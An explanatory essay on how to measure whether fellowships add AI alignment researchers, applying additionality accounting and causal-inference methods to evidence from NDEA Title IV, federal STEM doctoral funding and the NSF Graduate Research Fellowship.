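# What evidence on fellowship programs implies for growing the alignment workforce

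## What would it mean for a fellowship to add a researcher?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems safe and keep them to the goals people intend. Most of it is experimental machine learning. Some researchers study the internal workings of trained models (interpretability), some build safeguards meant to hold even when a model works against its operators (AI control), and some look for ways to supervise systems whose output people cannot easily check (scalable oversight). Others test models for dangerous abilities or do theoretical work that draws on mathematics and philosophy. The alignment workforce is made up of people whose main paid work is this kind of research. Funders and nonprofits have been trying to enlarge it with fellowships, training programs and mentorship, and they judge the results mostly by where alumni work afterward.

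The United States has funded the training of researchers in other sciences for about seventy years, through the National Defense Education Act (NDEA) of 1958, the National Science Foundation's Graduate Research Fellowship Program (GRFP) and the training awards of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Economists have studied some of these programs with methods that separate, with varying success, the effect of an award from the quality of the people who won it. A funder of alignment programs can use both the findings and the methods, but only after defining what counts as an added researcher.

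### The kinds of program

Part-time courses take the least time. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* course takes 30 hours, spread evenly over six weeks or six days. For each session, participants spend two to three hours reading and writing, then join about eight peers and a facilitator for a two-hour video discussion. Bootcamps provide more teaching over a few full-time weeks, usually in person. Participants work through programming exercises on language models and, ideally, finish able to run experiments on someone else's research team.

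Participants in a mentored fellowship do research for about three months. MATS, a nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London, has trained more than 500 people this way since late 2021. MATS's *Autumn 2026* page describes a full-time program of 10 to 12 weeks in which each fellow works on a research project and meets a mentor for at least an hour a week, while a research manager helps with planning and obstacles. Applicants submit a general application and then, depending on the mentor, complete interviews, work tests, coding assessments or writing samples. Fellows who do well can apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding. At 40 hours a week, the main program takes 400 to 480 hours, much longer than a course. Someone who is a researcher three years after taking a 30-hour course has done many other things in between that could have contributed.

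Doctoral and postdoctoral fellowships run for years, and the word has a stricter meaning there, to distinguish them from other kinds of student support. A fellowship is money that a funder awards to a person for a period of research or training. With a traineeship, an institution holds the money and picks the student. With a research assistantship, a supervisor pays the student from a research grant to work on that grant. Students who don't get a fellowship often do the doctorate anyway with one of these other kinds of support, so studies of doctoral fellowships tend to compare one kind of support with another. Someone rejected by a three-month alignment program may have no comparable option, or may get into a rival program a month later. Because these alternatives differ so much, a result from one setting can't be applied to another until someone has checked what applicants would do without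 the fellowship.

### Five outcomes behind one placement

Programs usually report the share of alumni who now work in the field. For MATS, the share is 80%, according to its home page, *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*. The economist Adam Jaffe illustrates the problem with such figures in *Performance Evaluation of Policies and Programmes* (2013), where he compares a policy to a new drug. A patient's recovery isn't enough to show that the drug worked, because some patients recover anyway. The drug's effect is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same people without it.

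A hypothetical program has 20 fellows. Two years later, 15 of them hold alignment research positions, and the program reports a placement rate of 75%.

Three of the 15 were headed for jobs in finance and software and would have stayed in those fields without the fellowship. This is new entry, which is what most people picture when they hear that a fellowship has produced a researcher.

Another two were already researchers in other parts of computer science, and the fellowship redirected them to alignment. Alignment gains experienced researchers whom other fields lose. This may well be a good trade, but it doesn't change the total number of scientists.

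Eight would have entered the field within the two years without the program, but an average of six months later. The benefit from these eight is about an extra half-year of work each, after which the field has the same people it would have had anyway.

The remaining two had spent years on the robustness of image classifiers (how well a model performs on altered inputs) and now describe much the same work as AI safety. This relabelling increases the number of people counted in the field without changing the research. It is also the hardest of these outcomes to spot from outside, since job titles and keywords in abstracts change in the same way whether or not the work did.

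Displacement can occur in all of these cases, because it depends on the post rather than on how the fellow reached it. If a laboratory had one opening and would otherwise have hired an equally able outsider, hiring the fellow leaves the headcount unchanged, even if the fellow is new to the subject. The outsider may then take another alignment post and displace a third person. The chain ends either when someone fills a post that would have stayed empty, in which case the field has grown, or when someone leaves for other work. Suppose two of the five posts taken by the new entrants and redirected researchers would otherwise have gone to someone just as good.

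### The accounting

The number of researchers a program adds is then

researchers added = N × (p1 − p0) × (1 − d)

where N is the number of fellows, p1 the share of them in the field afterwards, p0 the share who would have been there anyway, and d the share of posts that an equally able person would have filled. In the invented program p1 is 15/20, or 0.75. Ten of the fellows would have been doing this work by then regardless (the eight who came early and the two with the new label), so p0 is 0.5. With d at 2/5, the sum is 20 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 3. Fifteen placements, three researchers.

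Only p1 is easy to observe. Depending on p0 and d, a program with the same 15 placements could have added anywhere from zero to 15 researchers, or even reduced the number if it put off some people who would otherwise have stayed in research. The result also depends on what counts as being in the field. An analyst who went by job titles would miss that the two relabelled fellows had been doing the work all along, and would therefore set p0 at 0.4 and calculate 4.2 added researchers instead of three.

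British government economists have long used a fuller version of this sum for housing and regeneration projects. The Homes and Communities Agency's *Additionality Guide* (2014) starts from the gross effect of a project and takes off the part that benefits people outside the target group (leakage), the part that losses elsewhere offset (displacement), and the part that arises when a firm swaps one worker for another to collect a subsidy (substitution). It then multiplies the remainder to allow for knock-on effects. In symbols:

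net impact = [G × (1 − L) × (1 − D) × (1 − S) × M] − [G\* × (1 − L\*) × (1 − D\*) × (1 − S\*) × M\*]

The starred terms describe the reference case, in which the project does not go ahead. The longer formula reduces to the shorter one when G is N × p1, G\* is N × p0, both halves use the same displacement rate, leakage and substitution are zero, and the multiplier is one. The government has since withdrawn the Homes and Communities Agency (now Homes England) guide as out of date, but the terms are still current. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) lists displacement, substitution and leakage among the things to assess when a policy affects some places more than others.

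The short version of the formula uses a multiplier of one, which understates the effect of an alumnus who founds a research organisation and so creates posts for other people. It also counts only the number of researchers, so it leaves out the benefit of making someone a better researcher if they would have been in the field regardless. Its single displacement rate is a simplification too, because d should be the rate for the posts that the program's extra entrants took, which may differ from the rate for alumni in general.

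Acceleration needs its own line, because the unit is different:

researcher-years gained = N × months saved / 12

Here "months saved" is the average over all N fellows, including those who saved none. Eight of the 20 fellows save six months each, so the average is 2.4 months, and 20 × 2.4 / 12 gives four researcher-years. Comparing this with the three added researchers requires guessing how long they will stay. If each does five years of alignment research, new entry and redirection together add 15 researcher-years, compared with four from acceleration. The four should get more weight if research done soon is worth much more than research done later. Four is also an upper limit, because a fellow who starts a job six months early adds nothing to the field if someone equally able would have held it for those months.

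Acceleration is still a gain. The definition of additionality in the Homes and Communities Agency guide covers activity that takes place "earlier" as well as activity that takes place at all, and MATS says it aims to "accelerate researchers". But acceleration is easy to confuse with new entry if outcomes are measured too early. Suppose all 15 fellows found their posts straight after the program, and an evaluator checked only then, before any of the eight could have arrived unaided. At that point p0 is only 0.1, and the formula gives 20 × 0.65 × 0.6 = 7.8 added researchers. Two years later it gives three. The gap between fellows and comparable people closes over time if the program accelerated entry, but stays open if it produced new entry, so a single survey a few months after a cohort ends cannot distinguish the two.

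### Estimating who would have come anyway

Nobody can observe p0 directly, so the usual substitute is a group of people who did not get the fellowship. This comparison usually suffers from a selection effect, a difference in outcomes that comes from who got in rather than from what the program did. Suppose the invented program had 200 applicants, scored each application out of 100, and took the 20 who reached 80. Those 20 had better research records and probably more determination than the other 180, so a larger share of them would have ended up in the field without the program. Comparing fellows with computer science graduates in general is worse, because every applicant had already shown an interest in alignment. Comparing the same fellows before and after the program does not help much either, because people in their twenties mostly had no job beforehand and were on their way to getting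 one anyway.

Frontier Economics' *Rapid Evidence Review of Counterfactual Methodologies to Evaluate Research & Innovation Programmes* (2024), commissioned by the British public funder UK Research and Innovation, grades research designs from 1 to 5 by how firmly they support a causal claim. A simple comparison of participants with non-participants is at level 1. Matching and difference-in-differences reach level 3, regression discontinuity and instrumental variables level 4, and randomised trials level 5. The scale is useful, but it doesn't show which people each design measures the effect for, and a funder needs to know that just as much.

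A matched comparison pairs each fellow with a non-fellow who looks the same on paper, with the same degree, similar grades and as many publications. When there are too many characteristics to match one by one, analysts use propensity score matching, which estimates each person's probability of admission from the recorded data and pairs people with similar probabilities. The result is an average effect on the fellows who have a match, which is close to the quantity in the formula. This works only if nothing unrecorded influences both admission and later career. That is a strong assumption here, because interviewers can see how badly a person wants to work on alignment, which the data don't record and which surely affects where the person works two years later.

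Comparing fellows with near-miss applicants, those who scored just below the threshold, can reduce the selection effect. Near-miss applicants also wanted the fellowship, applied in the same round, and impressed the readers almost as much. With a threshold of 80, the simplest version compares applicants who scored 80 to 84 with those who scored 75 to 79 and treats the difference in their outcomes as the program's effect. To the extent that a few points on the application predict outcomes regardless of the fellowship, this estimate still includes part of the selection effect.

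Regression discontinuity deals with that leftover part. Its first users, Thistlethwaite and Campbell, applied it in 1960 to merit awards for students, a case very like a fellowship. In the simplest form, as set out by Lee and Lemieux (2010), in *Regression Discontinuity Designs in Economics*, the analyst fits

Y = α + τD + βX + ε

where Y is the later outcome, X the application score, D equals 1 for applicants at or above the threshold and 0 for the rest, and ε stands for everything else. The slope β takes care of the ordinary tendency of higher-scoring applicants to do better. If outcomes rise smoothly with the score and then jump at exactly 80, there is no reason for the jump except the fellowship, and τ is its size.

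The argument requires that applicants cannot precisely control their scores, though they can influence them by preparing or by being good. As long as luck decides whether an applicant scores 79 or 81, the people on either side of the threshold are as alike as two groups sorted by coin flip. Lee and Lemieux stress that this is partly testable, because earlier publications, age, and anything else settled before the decision should show no jump at the threshold. A jump would suggest that someone manipulated the scores, for instance a reader who knew the cut-off and raised a favourite's score to meet it. An admission process in which mentors pick freely from a shortlist may have no usable threshold.

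The other difficulty is sample size. Of 200 applicants, perhaps a dozen score within three points of the cutoff, too few to learn much from. The analyst has to include applicants further from the cutoff, and the estimate then depends on fitting the right line or curve to their data.

Even a flawless regression discontinuity estimates the effect at the admission threshold, which can differ from the average effect on all fellows. In the invented program, five of the 20 fellows are in the field because of it, an average effect of 25 percentage points. Suppose two of those five are among the five lowest-scoring fellows and three are among the other 15. The effect near the threshold is then 40 points, and an evaluator who applied it to the whole cohort would report 20 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 4.8 added researchers instead of three. That pattern is plausible if the strongest applicants would have entered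 the field anyway. But perhaps the strongest applicants benefit most from a good mentor. All five might then be among the top 15, the effect at the threshold would be zero, and an evaluator might recommend closing a program that had added three researchers. Outcomes near the threshold can't show which pattern holds among higher-scoring fellows. The threshold effect is the right number for deciding whether to offer a few more places, but it can be badly wrong for deciding whether the program should exist.

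Dong and Lewbel (2015), in *Identifying the Effect of Changing the Policy Threshold in Regression Discontinuity Models*, show how to estimate a program's effect on applicants slightly beyond the admission threshold. The slope of outcomes against scores just above the threshold, minus the slope just below it, is the rate at which the program's effect changes with the score. An analyst can use that rate to estimate how the effect would change if the program lowered its threshold a little, provided that lowering it does not itself change how the fellowship works. This is useful to a program planning five more places, but it reveals little about the effect on applicants far from the threshold, such as one who scored 97.

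An instrumental variable shifts a person's chance of getting the fellowship and affects the later career in no other way. Suppose the invented program assigns applications to readers at random, and some readers are generous. Applicants who draw a generous reader get in ten percentage points more often, and two years later they are four points more likely to be in the field. If the reader matters only through admission, ten extra admissions per hundred applicants produced four extra researchers, so the effect of admission is 4/10, or 40 points. This is the effect on people whose admission depended on which reader they drew. They are borderline cases again, though spread over a wider range than the applicants within a point or two of 80. The calculation would fail if generous readers also sent encouraging comments to the people they rejected. Frontier Economics names the difficulty of finding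 a valid instrument as the method's main challenge. Lee and Lemieux explain that an instrument is harder to defend than a threshold because the analyst usually has to assume that the instrument is as good as random, whereas near a threshold the randomness follows from people's lack of precise control over their scores.

Difference-in-differences compares the change in one group with the change in another. If fellows' yearly output rises by two papers and a comparison group's rises by one over the same period, the estimated effect is one paper a year. Lasting differences between the groups cancel out, and so does a general boom in AI research that lifts both. The estimate is valid only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the program, which is hard to test because the analyst sees only their trends before it began. The result is an average effect for those who took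 part. The method is hard to use for measuring entry into a field, because hardly anyone in either group was in the field before the fellowship and there is no earlier trend to compare. It works better for comparing whole universities or research topics that received money in a given year with others that did not.

A lottery among qualified applicants removes the selection effect. If the invented program had judged 40 people good enough and drawn 20 names, the outcomes of the other 20 could be used to estimate p0, though with considerable chance error in groups that small. The estimated effect is an average over everyone in the draw, so if the program had first admitted its five favourites outright, the lottery would not measure the effect on them. Some winners decline the place and some losers get into another program, so comparing the two groups measures the effect of an offer rather than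 of taking part. Losers also have little reason to answer a survey two years later. Frontier Economics searched specifically for randomised trials that funders had built into research and innovation programs and found only one, which suggests that such trials are rare.

All these designs address p0, but none of them estimates d. Displacement can also distort the comparison between fellows and rejected applicants. Suppose one fellow and one rejected applicant want the same job. The fellow gets it because of the fellowship, and the rejected applicant, who would otherwise have been hired, goes into software. The study records one success and one failure, the largest effect it could find, but the field has the same number of people as it would have had without the fellowship. Choosing fellows by a perfect lottery would not remove this error. Estimating d requires finding out from employers whom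 they would have hired instead.

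## Did the National Defense Education Act and later federal money increase the number of scientists?

A study can detect whether fellows displace other students if it counts everyone in training, but not if it follows only fellows and rejected applicants. If the government pays for 100 more doctoral students and the number of new PhDs rises by 100, then on balance the extra students did not take places from others, and the government did not simply pay for people who would have finished with other funding. Economists have recently applied this reasoning to several decades of American science funding. The evidence on Title IV of the NDEA, which Congress wrote specifically to enlarge graduate education, is older and much weaker.

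### What Title IV paid for

The National Defense Education Act (NDEA) became law in September 1958, eleven months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Most of its provisions dealt with matters such as student loans and the teaching of science and languages in schools, but Title IV established graduate fellowships. It authorised the federal Commissioner of Education to award 1,000 in the first fiscal year and 1,500 in each of the next three, or 5,500 in all. Each fellowship could last up to three academic years. The program kept appointing fellows until 1973.

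Under Title IV, the Commissioner could award fellowships only to people whom a university had accepted into a graduate program he had approved, and he could approve only new programs or expansions of existing ones. The programs also had to spread the training of college teachers more widely across the country, and universities had to give preference to applicants interested in college teaching. The student received a stipend, and the university received a payment toward the cost of the program. Title IV did not limit the fellowships to the sciences.

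Although the law called these awards fellowships, they were partly like traineeships, because the places went to universities that got programs approved. Title IV could increase the number of PhDs by making graduate study affordable for people who would otherwise have taken jobs, or by leading universities to open programs they would not otherwise have had. If a university started a chemistry doctorate because of the subsidy, its students without fellowships also owed their places to the Act, so comparing fellows with them would understate the Act's effect.

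### The evaluations of Title IV

*Career Achievements of the NDEA (Title IV) Fellows of 1959-1973* (1977), a National Research Council report to the US Office of Education, tracked whether fellows earned a PhD, joined a university faculty and later supervised dissertations themselves. It also covered the time between bachelor's degree and doctorate, and used fellows' plans when they received the PhD as an early indicator of their later careers.

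These outcomes were worth measuring. Dissertation supervision is especially useful to track in a program meant to produce university teachers, because someone who trains ten PhDs enlarges the field by more than a placement rate shows. Time to the doctorate helps show whether the program sped up training, since a student with a stipend has less need to take paid work that delays the thesis. But completion and career rates are versions of p1, the share of fellows who reach a given outcome, and the program's effect depends just as much on p0, the share who would have reached it without the fellowship. Every fellow had already been admitted to a graduate program, and many would presumably have enrolled anyway and lived on a teaching post, a research assistantship or a spouse's salary.

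Other doctoral students are an imperfect comparison group for Title IV fellows, because universities chose the fellows and probably favoured people who were likely to finish. Faculty status also depends heavily on when someone graduated. Universities hired quickly for much of the 1960s, but the academic market for physicists, among others, collapsed around 1970. A fellow from 1960 could therefore look more successful than one from 1970 even if the fellowship had the same effect on both.

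Nearly thirty years later, the White House asked a policy institute at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) to review the law. Flattau, Bracken and colleagues (2005), in *The National Defense Education Act of 1958*, used available data and historical texts to examine four of the law's ten major provisions, including the fellowships. They concluded that the four provisions "contributed to general upward trends" while in force and enabled students from a wider range of incomes to attend and finish college.

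The trends were upward, but they would very likely have been upward without Title IV, because enrolments were growing and the government was spending more on research, which created assistantships for students and jobs for graduates. *Investing in the Best and Brightest* (Freeman, 2006) goes further than the IDA review and says that NDEA and National Science Foundation (NSF) fellowships together "induced" many young Americans to take up science and engineering. That may well be true, but the paper also lists higher research spending as part of the same response to Sputnik, and we can't tell from a national trend how much the fellowships and the research spending each contributed.

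No modern causal study of Title IV appears to exist. One might be feasible if records survive of which programs the Commissioner approved and rejected. An economist could then compare how many doctorates the two groups produced before and after the decision. This comparison could overstate the effect of the money, because departments that already planned to expand may have been more likely to apply and to qualify, and their numbers might have risen without it.

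### Does one more funded trainee mean one more PhD?

There is better evidence on federal support for doctoral training as a whole. In *Funding the U.S. Scientific Training Ecosystem*, Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assembled data on nearly everyone who had earned a PhD in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) at an American university since 1950. They used language models to analyse 1.2 million dissertations, according to Maryland Today's *UMD Among Top 5 Doctorate Producers in 5 Critical Tech Areas*, and found that the federal government had supported 40% of doctoral trainees. They also found that each additional government-funded trainee adds roughly one PhD.

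A simplified version of the relationship is

total PhDs = a + b × government-funded PhDs + other influences

where b is the number of extra PhDs that go with each extra government-funded one. Take an invented field that produces 1,000 PhDs a year, 400 of them with government support, and suppose the government decides to pay for 50 more. With b at one, the total rises to 1,050. With b at zero it stays at 1,000, because the government has merely taken over the bill for 50 students whom a university, company or foundation would have supported. A value above one is also possible, for instance if a federal grant sets up a laboratory that then takes students on other money.

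The one-for-one result therefore means that, on average, federal support crowded out little or no other support for doctoral students.

Shvadron and colleagues estimate the effect from differences in government support across agencies and over time. Agencies fund different mixes of fields, and their budgets rise and fall at different times. If one agency's budget grows while another's shrinks, the fields that depend on the first should gain PhDs relative to the fields that depend on the second. This comparison is much more informative than a national trend, because a general rise in university enrolment would affect both sets of fields.

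The main threat to the estimate is that agencies may fund fields that are already growing quickly. Rising industry salaries could draw students into computer science just as an agency decides to prioritize computing. The resulting bias could be large. In the invented field, a boom that raised every kind of support by 10% would add 100 PhDs, 40 of them government-funded. That is 2.5 extra PhDs for each extra government-funded one, even though the government caused none of the growth. An estimate of one could therefore combine a true effect well below one with some of this upward bias. Budget changes unrelated to a field's prospects reduce the problem, but it is hard to be sure that all the changes are unrelated. The paper describes its evidence only as "suggesting" the one-for-one effect.

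There are two more reasons not to apply this result to Title IV. First, the researchers had about 96% of dissertations since 2000 but only 75% over the whole period, so coverage must be lowest in the early decades, when Title IV was operating. Second, "government-funded" usually doesn't mean funded by a fellowship. According to figures cited by GAO, the congressional watchdog, 69% of full-time graduate researchers with federal support in 2021 received it indirectly through grants, typically as research assistants. The one-for-one estimate is an average over all forms of support, and a dollar spent on fellowships could have a larger or smaller effect.

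### How many doctorates come from research grants?

*Federal Research Funding and STEM Education* (Cook, Ghose and Khmelnitskaya, 2026) uses data from 200 American research universities between 1971 and 2016. It estimates that federal research grants generate 27.4% of STEM doctorates and 14.7% of undergraduate STEM degrees, with the effects concentrated in biology and engineering.

The method is a triple difference, which extends the difference-in-differences design by adding another comparison. It uses changes over time, differences between universities in how their funding changed, and differences between STEM and non-STEM fields at the same university. Two invented universities show why all three help:

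| | Rise in STEM doctorates | Rise in non-STEM doctorates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| University A (large funding increase) | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| University B (no funding increase) | 15 | 3 | 12 |
| A minus B | 25 | 7 | 18 |

University A's STEM doctorates grew by 25 more than the other university's. Its history and literature doctorates also grew by seven more, and the grants should have had little effect in those fields, so University A was probably expanding for other reasons. Subtracting the seven leaves an estimated 18 additional STEM doctorates due to the grants.

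This comparison works only if the grants don't affect non-STEM fields, and Cook and colleagues recognise that they might. Suppose five students at University A who would have done doctorates in economics or history switch to engineering because the grants have created places there. STEM gains five doctorates and non-STEM loses five, so the gap between them widens by ten, twice the true increase in STEM. Universities could also use money the grants free up to expand the humanities, which would make the estimate too low. Cook and colleagues therefore check the result against several non-STEM fields. If students were leaving one field in particular, an estimate based on a different field should be lower.

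Any triple difference has a harder time accounting for changes that affect only the sciences at only some universities. For example, a university that recruits strong biologists will win more grants and attract more doctoral students, but the students may come for the biologists rather than the funding. Comparing biology with history at the same university doesn't remove this bias. Researchers can address it by using funding changes that begin outside the university, such as shifts in an agency's national budget.

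The World Bank, which published the paper, had a reviewer rerun the code. Sabiti (2026) reproduced every main table and figure, though the authors had to run the first stage because access to some of the data was restricted. The check rules out many calculation errors, but it does not show whether the comparison isolates the effect of the money.

Rough arithmetic allows a comparison between this estimate and the one-for-one result. If the government supports 40% of doctoral trainees, and 69% of those are on grants, then grants support about 28% of all trainees. Under one-for-one, removing those grants would reduce the number of doctorates by about 28%, almost exactly what Cook and colleagues find. The match is mildly reassuring, though it is closer than we should expect from three numbers that come from different years and populations. Both estimates would be too high, however, if money tends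 to go where science is already growing.

Research grants rarely pay undergraduates, so the extra bachelor's degrees must come mostly from something else, such as more teaching or better laboratories. Cook and colleagues also estimate that a year's federal research funding leads universities to create about 161 doctoral programs within seven years, equal to 6.3% of the average number on offer. Research grants seem to produce these programs as a side effect, whereas Title IV funded new programs deliberately. A funder who pays only for individual trainees may therefore be neglecting universities' capacity to train them.

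That doesn't make grants a cheap way to produce PhDs. In astronomy, *The Production Rate and Employment of Ph.D. Astronomers* (2007) finds that an extra $100 million of federal research funding is associated with 40 to 50 more PhDs four years later, or $2 million to $2.5 million per PhD. This is only a correlation, and the cost per PhD counts all the extra funding as spending on students, when most of it was presumably meant to pay for astronomy research.

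### What happened when the money went away

Funding cuts offer a different test of whether federal money affects the number of scientists, because politicians sometimes cut research for reasons unrelated to the state of the science. Between 1945 and 1970, the Department of Defense was one of the largest funders of American university research, and the most important one in the physical sciences and engineering. By the mid-1970s, political pressures had reduced this funding by nearly two-thirds, and it never fully recovered. *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) finds that the cuts reduced the number of university scientists, PhD production and research output.

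Early-career scientists with Defense Department funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went into industry. Some became more likely to patent, but overall the funding cuts appear to have reduced science-based innovation in the related technologies.

This study compares scientists and fields that depended heavily on military money with those that did not. If the cuts mattered, the dependent ones should have fared worse after 1970. Because the pressure on the budget was political, there is less reason than in the other studies to worry that money followed success. If the government had withdrawn from these subjects because they had run out of good problems, scientists would have left for that reason too, and the data could not have separated that effect from the effect of the cuts.

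But the military cuts coincided with other setbacks for the same people. The government was winding down the Apollo program, which had employed many physicists and engineers, and most graduate students had lost their deferment from the Vietnam draft in 1968. Physical scientists and engineers felt these changes more than botanists did, and they also depended most on the Defense Department. Comparing fields could therefore overstate the damage done by the military cuts. Comparing scientists within a field helps, but those who had taken military money may have been doing more applied work, with better contacts in industry, and so would have found it easier to leave even without the cuts.

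Despite these doubts, the study adds evidence about people who had already finished their training, whereas the work on growth shows only how many people enter it. The 1970s cuts suggest that some trained scientists stay in universities only while someone pays for their research. Cutting funding need not have the opposite effect of increasing it. A student who didn't start a doctorate for lack of funding can start one when the money returns, but a physicist who has spent eight years at an electronics company may not come back.

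Something similar may be happening now. *Don't Push STEM Talent Out* (ITIF, 2026) reports that agencies have been terminating grants since early 2025 and that the administration's 2027 budget request would cut the NSF by 54%. The Association of American Universities reports that many universities have become more cautious about long-term commitments to new doctoral students in STEM. Both organisations are campaigning against the cuts, but this caution is what one would expect if grants pay for doctoral places.

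### More PhDs, but how many researchers?

Doctorates are easy to count because universities record them with a date and almost nobody earns two. But a doctorate is an intermediate outcome. Someone who earns a PhD in physics and then takes a job in insurance counts fully toward the one-for-one estimate without adding to the number of physicists.

How many of the extra graduates become researchers depends partly on jobs. If there are no new or vacant research posts, the extra graduates can only displace other people, and the field gains nobody, even if there is strong evidence that the money increased the number of PhDs. Counting everyone in training accounts for displacement only up to graduation. Displacement after that is a realistic worry, because the economist Paula Stephan lists a tendency to produce more PhDs than the market for research positions demands among the main challenges facing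 American universities.

Research grants reduce this problem a little because they pay for jobs as well as training. In *Estimating the Economic Effects of Federally Funded R&D* (2026), Campbell, Nelson and colleagues at the Congressional Budget Office estimate that 54% of federal spending on nondefense research and development goes to labour. That money supports more work by existing researchers and the training of new ones, which the office models separately. Only the training increases the number of researchers. A fellowship program without research money trains people but relies on others to employ them.

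The extra graduates may also differ from the average. Students who would have done a doctorate without federal money are probably more attached to research than those who enrolled because a funded place came up. If 70% of all PhDs in a field were still doing research ten years later, the share among the extra graduates might be 50%, or perhaps higher if the money mostly reached talented people who couldn't otherwise afford to study. National totals can't settle this because they don't separate the extra graduates from the rest.

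The best long-run data on careers don't fill the gap either. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025), by the same team as the one-for-one estimate, follows graduates through their publications and finds that 25% have left the United States within 15 years. This doesn't mean that the other 75% stay in American science, because the study includes only people with at least five publications linked to them, so graduates who gave up research early are mostly missing. A graduate who moves abroad may be just as productive a researcher. The move matters to a national government but much less to a funder of alignment research, who can benefit from work done in London as much as in Berkeley.

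It is even harder to establish whether people stay in the intended field. A dissertation's topic shows its author's field at graduation, but many people who write on machine learning will go on to work on advertising or trading. Gross and colleagues come closest to measuring the link between funding and later work when they find that fewer PhDs entered the defence industry and its suppliers after the military cuts. The drop could mean that the money had been steering people toward defence work, but it could also reflect fewer PhDs in the relevant subjects or fewer defence jobs.

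## What did the NSF Graduate Research Fellowship change for those who won it?

National totals can show whether federal money adds PhDs, but learning what a fellowship does for its winners requires following them alongside similar applicants who lost. Researchers have done this several times for the GRFP, which the NSF started in 1952 and which made about 48,000 awards in its first 60 years.

A GRFP fellow gets three years of support to use within five years and can transfer it between American universities. By 2021 the award was worth $138,000, including $36,000 for the university. Applicants are finishing college or have recently started graduate school. Most unsuccessful applicants become research or teaching assistants, so the studies compare a fellowship with an assistantship rather than with not attending graduate school.

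### The applicants who just missed

Panels of scientists rate the applications, placing the best in Quality Group 1 and the next best in Quality Group 2. They recommend both groups for fellowships, and the NSF makes the final choice. Anyone in Quality Group 2 who doesn't get a fellowship gets an honorable mention, which carries some prestige but no money. The NSF publishes the names of fellowship winners and honorable mentions, so researchers can look them up years later.

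Honorable mentions are near-miss applicants, so they are a far better comparison group for fellows than doctoral students in general. *Evaluation of the National Science Foundation's Graduate Research Fellowship Program* (Bartolone, Halverson and colleagues, 2014) reports that 87.7% of fellows in the life sciences finished a PhD within ten years, compared with 89.1% of honorable mentions and a national rate of 62.9%. Comparing fellows only with the national rate would misleadingly suggest that the fellowship raised completion by 25 percentage points.

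The two groups still differ in some ways. Among applicants from 1994 to 1998, women made up 60% of the Quality Group 2 fellows and 23% of the honorable mentions, so the NSF evidently considered more than the panels' ratings when it chose within the group. By 2009–2011 the shares were closer, at 53% and 47%. Over the whole period, 41% of Quality Group 2 fellows were still undergraduates when they won, compared with 28% of honorable mentions. Analysts can adjust for these differences because they are on record.

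People who got an honorable mention, then applied again and won, are harder to classify. Bartolone and colleagues counted them as fellows, while Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and D'Agostino (2021) excluded them from *Training across the academy*. Both choices remove some of the most determined and most improved people from the honorable-mention group, which probably makes the fellowship look a little better than it is.

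### Finishing the PhD

NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, conducted the 2014 evaluation under contract to the NSF. In 2012 it sampled 13,055 of the 28,579 people who had won a fellowship or an honorable mention between 1994 and 2011. About 78% responded (7,014 fellows and 3,199 honorable mentions), which is high for a survey that reached back 18 years. Quality Group 2 fellows responded slightly more often than honorable mentions (80% against 76%).

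To estimate the fellowship's effects, Bartolone and colleagues compared fellows with honorable mentions in Quality Group 2, leaving out Quality Group 1. They estimated each person's probability of winning (the propensity score) and gave more weight to people whose result was unlikely, instead of pairing people with similar scores. A fellow with a 25% chance of winning counts four times, as does an honorable mention with a 75% chance. As with matching, the groups could still differ in unrecorded ways, such as enthusiasm for research.

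After weighting, the fellowship had a reported "medium-sized" effect of 0.44 standard deviations on finishing a PhD within ten years. That number is hard to take literally for a yes-or-no outcome. Among honorable mentions, 78% finished, and an increase of 0.44 standard deviations would add about 18 percentage points, bringing the rate to about 96%. The completion rate for Quality Group 2 fellows was 81.6%. Their 3.7-point lead over honorable mentions was not statistically significant before weighting. It seems safest to treat the weighted result as evidence that the fellowship helped and to use the completion rates to judge how much.

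An earlier evaluation by Goldsmith, Presley and Cooley (2002), which the NORC team summarises, found a similar gap for people who applied a decade or two before:

| Award years | Quality Group 2 fellows with a PhD | Honorable mentions with a PhD |
|---|---|---|
| 1979–1988 (within 11 years) | 65–69% | 63–65% |
| 1994–1998 (within 10 years) | 76.9% | 73.2% |
| 1999–2004 (within 10 years, enrolled by 2002) | 86.2% | 83.1% |

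The gap between the two groups is about two to four points in every row. Completion in both groups rose by around ten points between the second row and the third, so an evaluator who compared fellows before and after a change to the program could easily mistake a general trend for the effect of that change.

Completion rates also vary by field. In computer science, 77.7% of Quality Group 2 fellows finished, compared with 61.6% of honorable mentions, and in engineering the figures were 72.6% and 61.2%. In chemistry and the life sciences, honorable mentions did as well as fellows or slightly better. Bartolone and colleagues found no difference in the fellowship's effect between fields once they adjusted for background, so these figures are only a hint that fellowships matter more where industry draws students away. That possibility is relevant to alignment because it recruits heavily from computer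 science.

Graddy-Reed and colleagues used public records instead of a survey. They matched winners and honorable mentions from 1995 to 2005 by sex, field, graduate school and type of undergraduate college. They then searched databases of dissertations and publications, looked up first jobs online, and matched again on details such as earlier publications. This left 3,678 people, split almost evenly between the two groups. Winning raised the chance of finishing a PhD by 2.5 percentage points.

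Selection may explain part of the 2.5-point difference. The public lists don't show quality groups, so the winners in this study include people from Quality Group 1, whom the panels had rated above every honorable mention. In the NORC data, Quality Group 1 fellows finished 2.2 points more often than Quality Group 2 fellows. If about half the winners came from the higher group, that alone could account for about one of the 2.5 points. The estimate could also be biased downward, because matching on department removes any benefit that comes from winners getting into stronger departments.

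If a fellowship raises the chance of finishing a PhD by 2.5 percentage points, it takes 40 fellowships to produce one additional PhD, which would cost $5.5 million at the 2021 price of a fellowship. The estimate from the national data is much higher, at about one additional PhD for each extra government-funded trainee, but it measures something different. When a student wins a GRFP award, the department no longer has to pay that student and can use the money for someone else. University administrators told the NORC interviewers that this happens. The extra PhD may therefore go to a student who never applied for the fellowship, and a comparison of winners with losers will miss it. Such a comparison may even understate the effect on winners, if some honorable mentions were supported by money that a classmate's award had freed.

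Funders of alignment fellowships can't count on the same effect, because it requires a host institution that would otherwise have paid for the fellow and that spends the savings on another trainee. A three-month program whose applicants have no other funding frees no money for another trainee.

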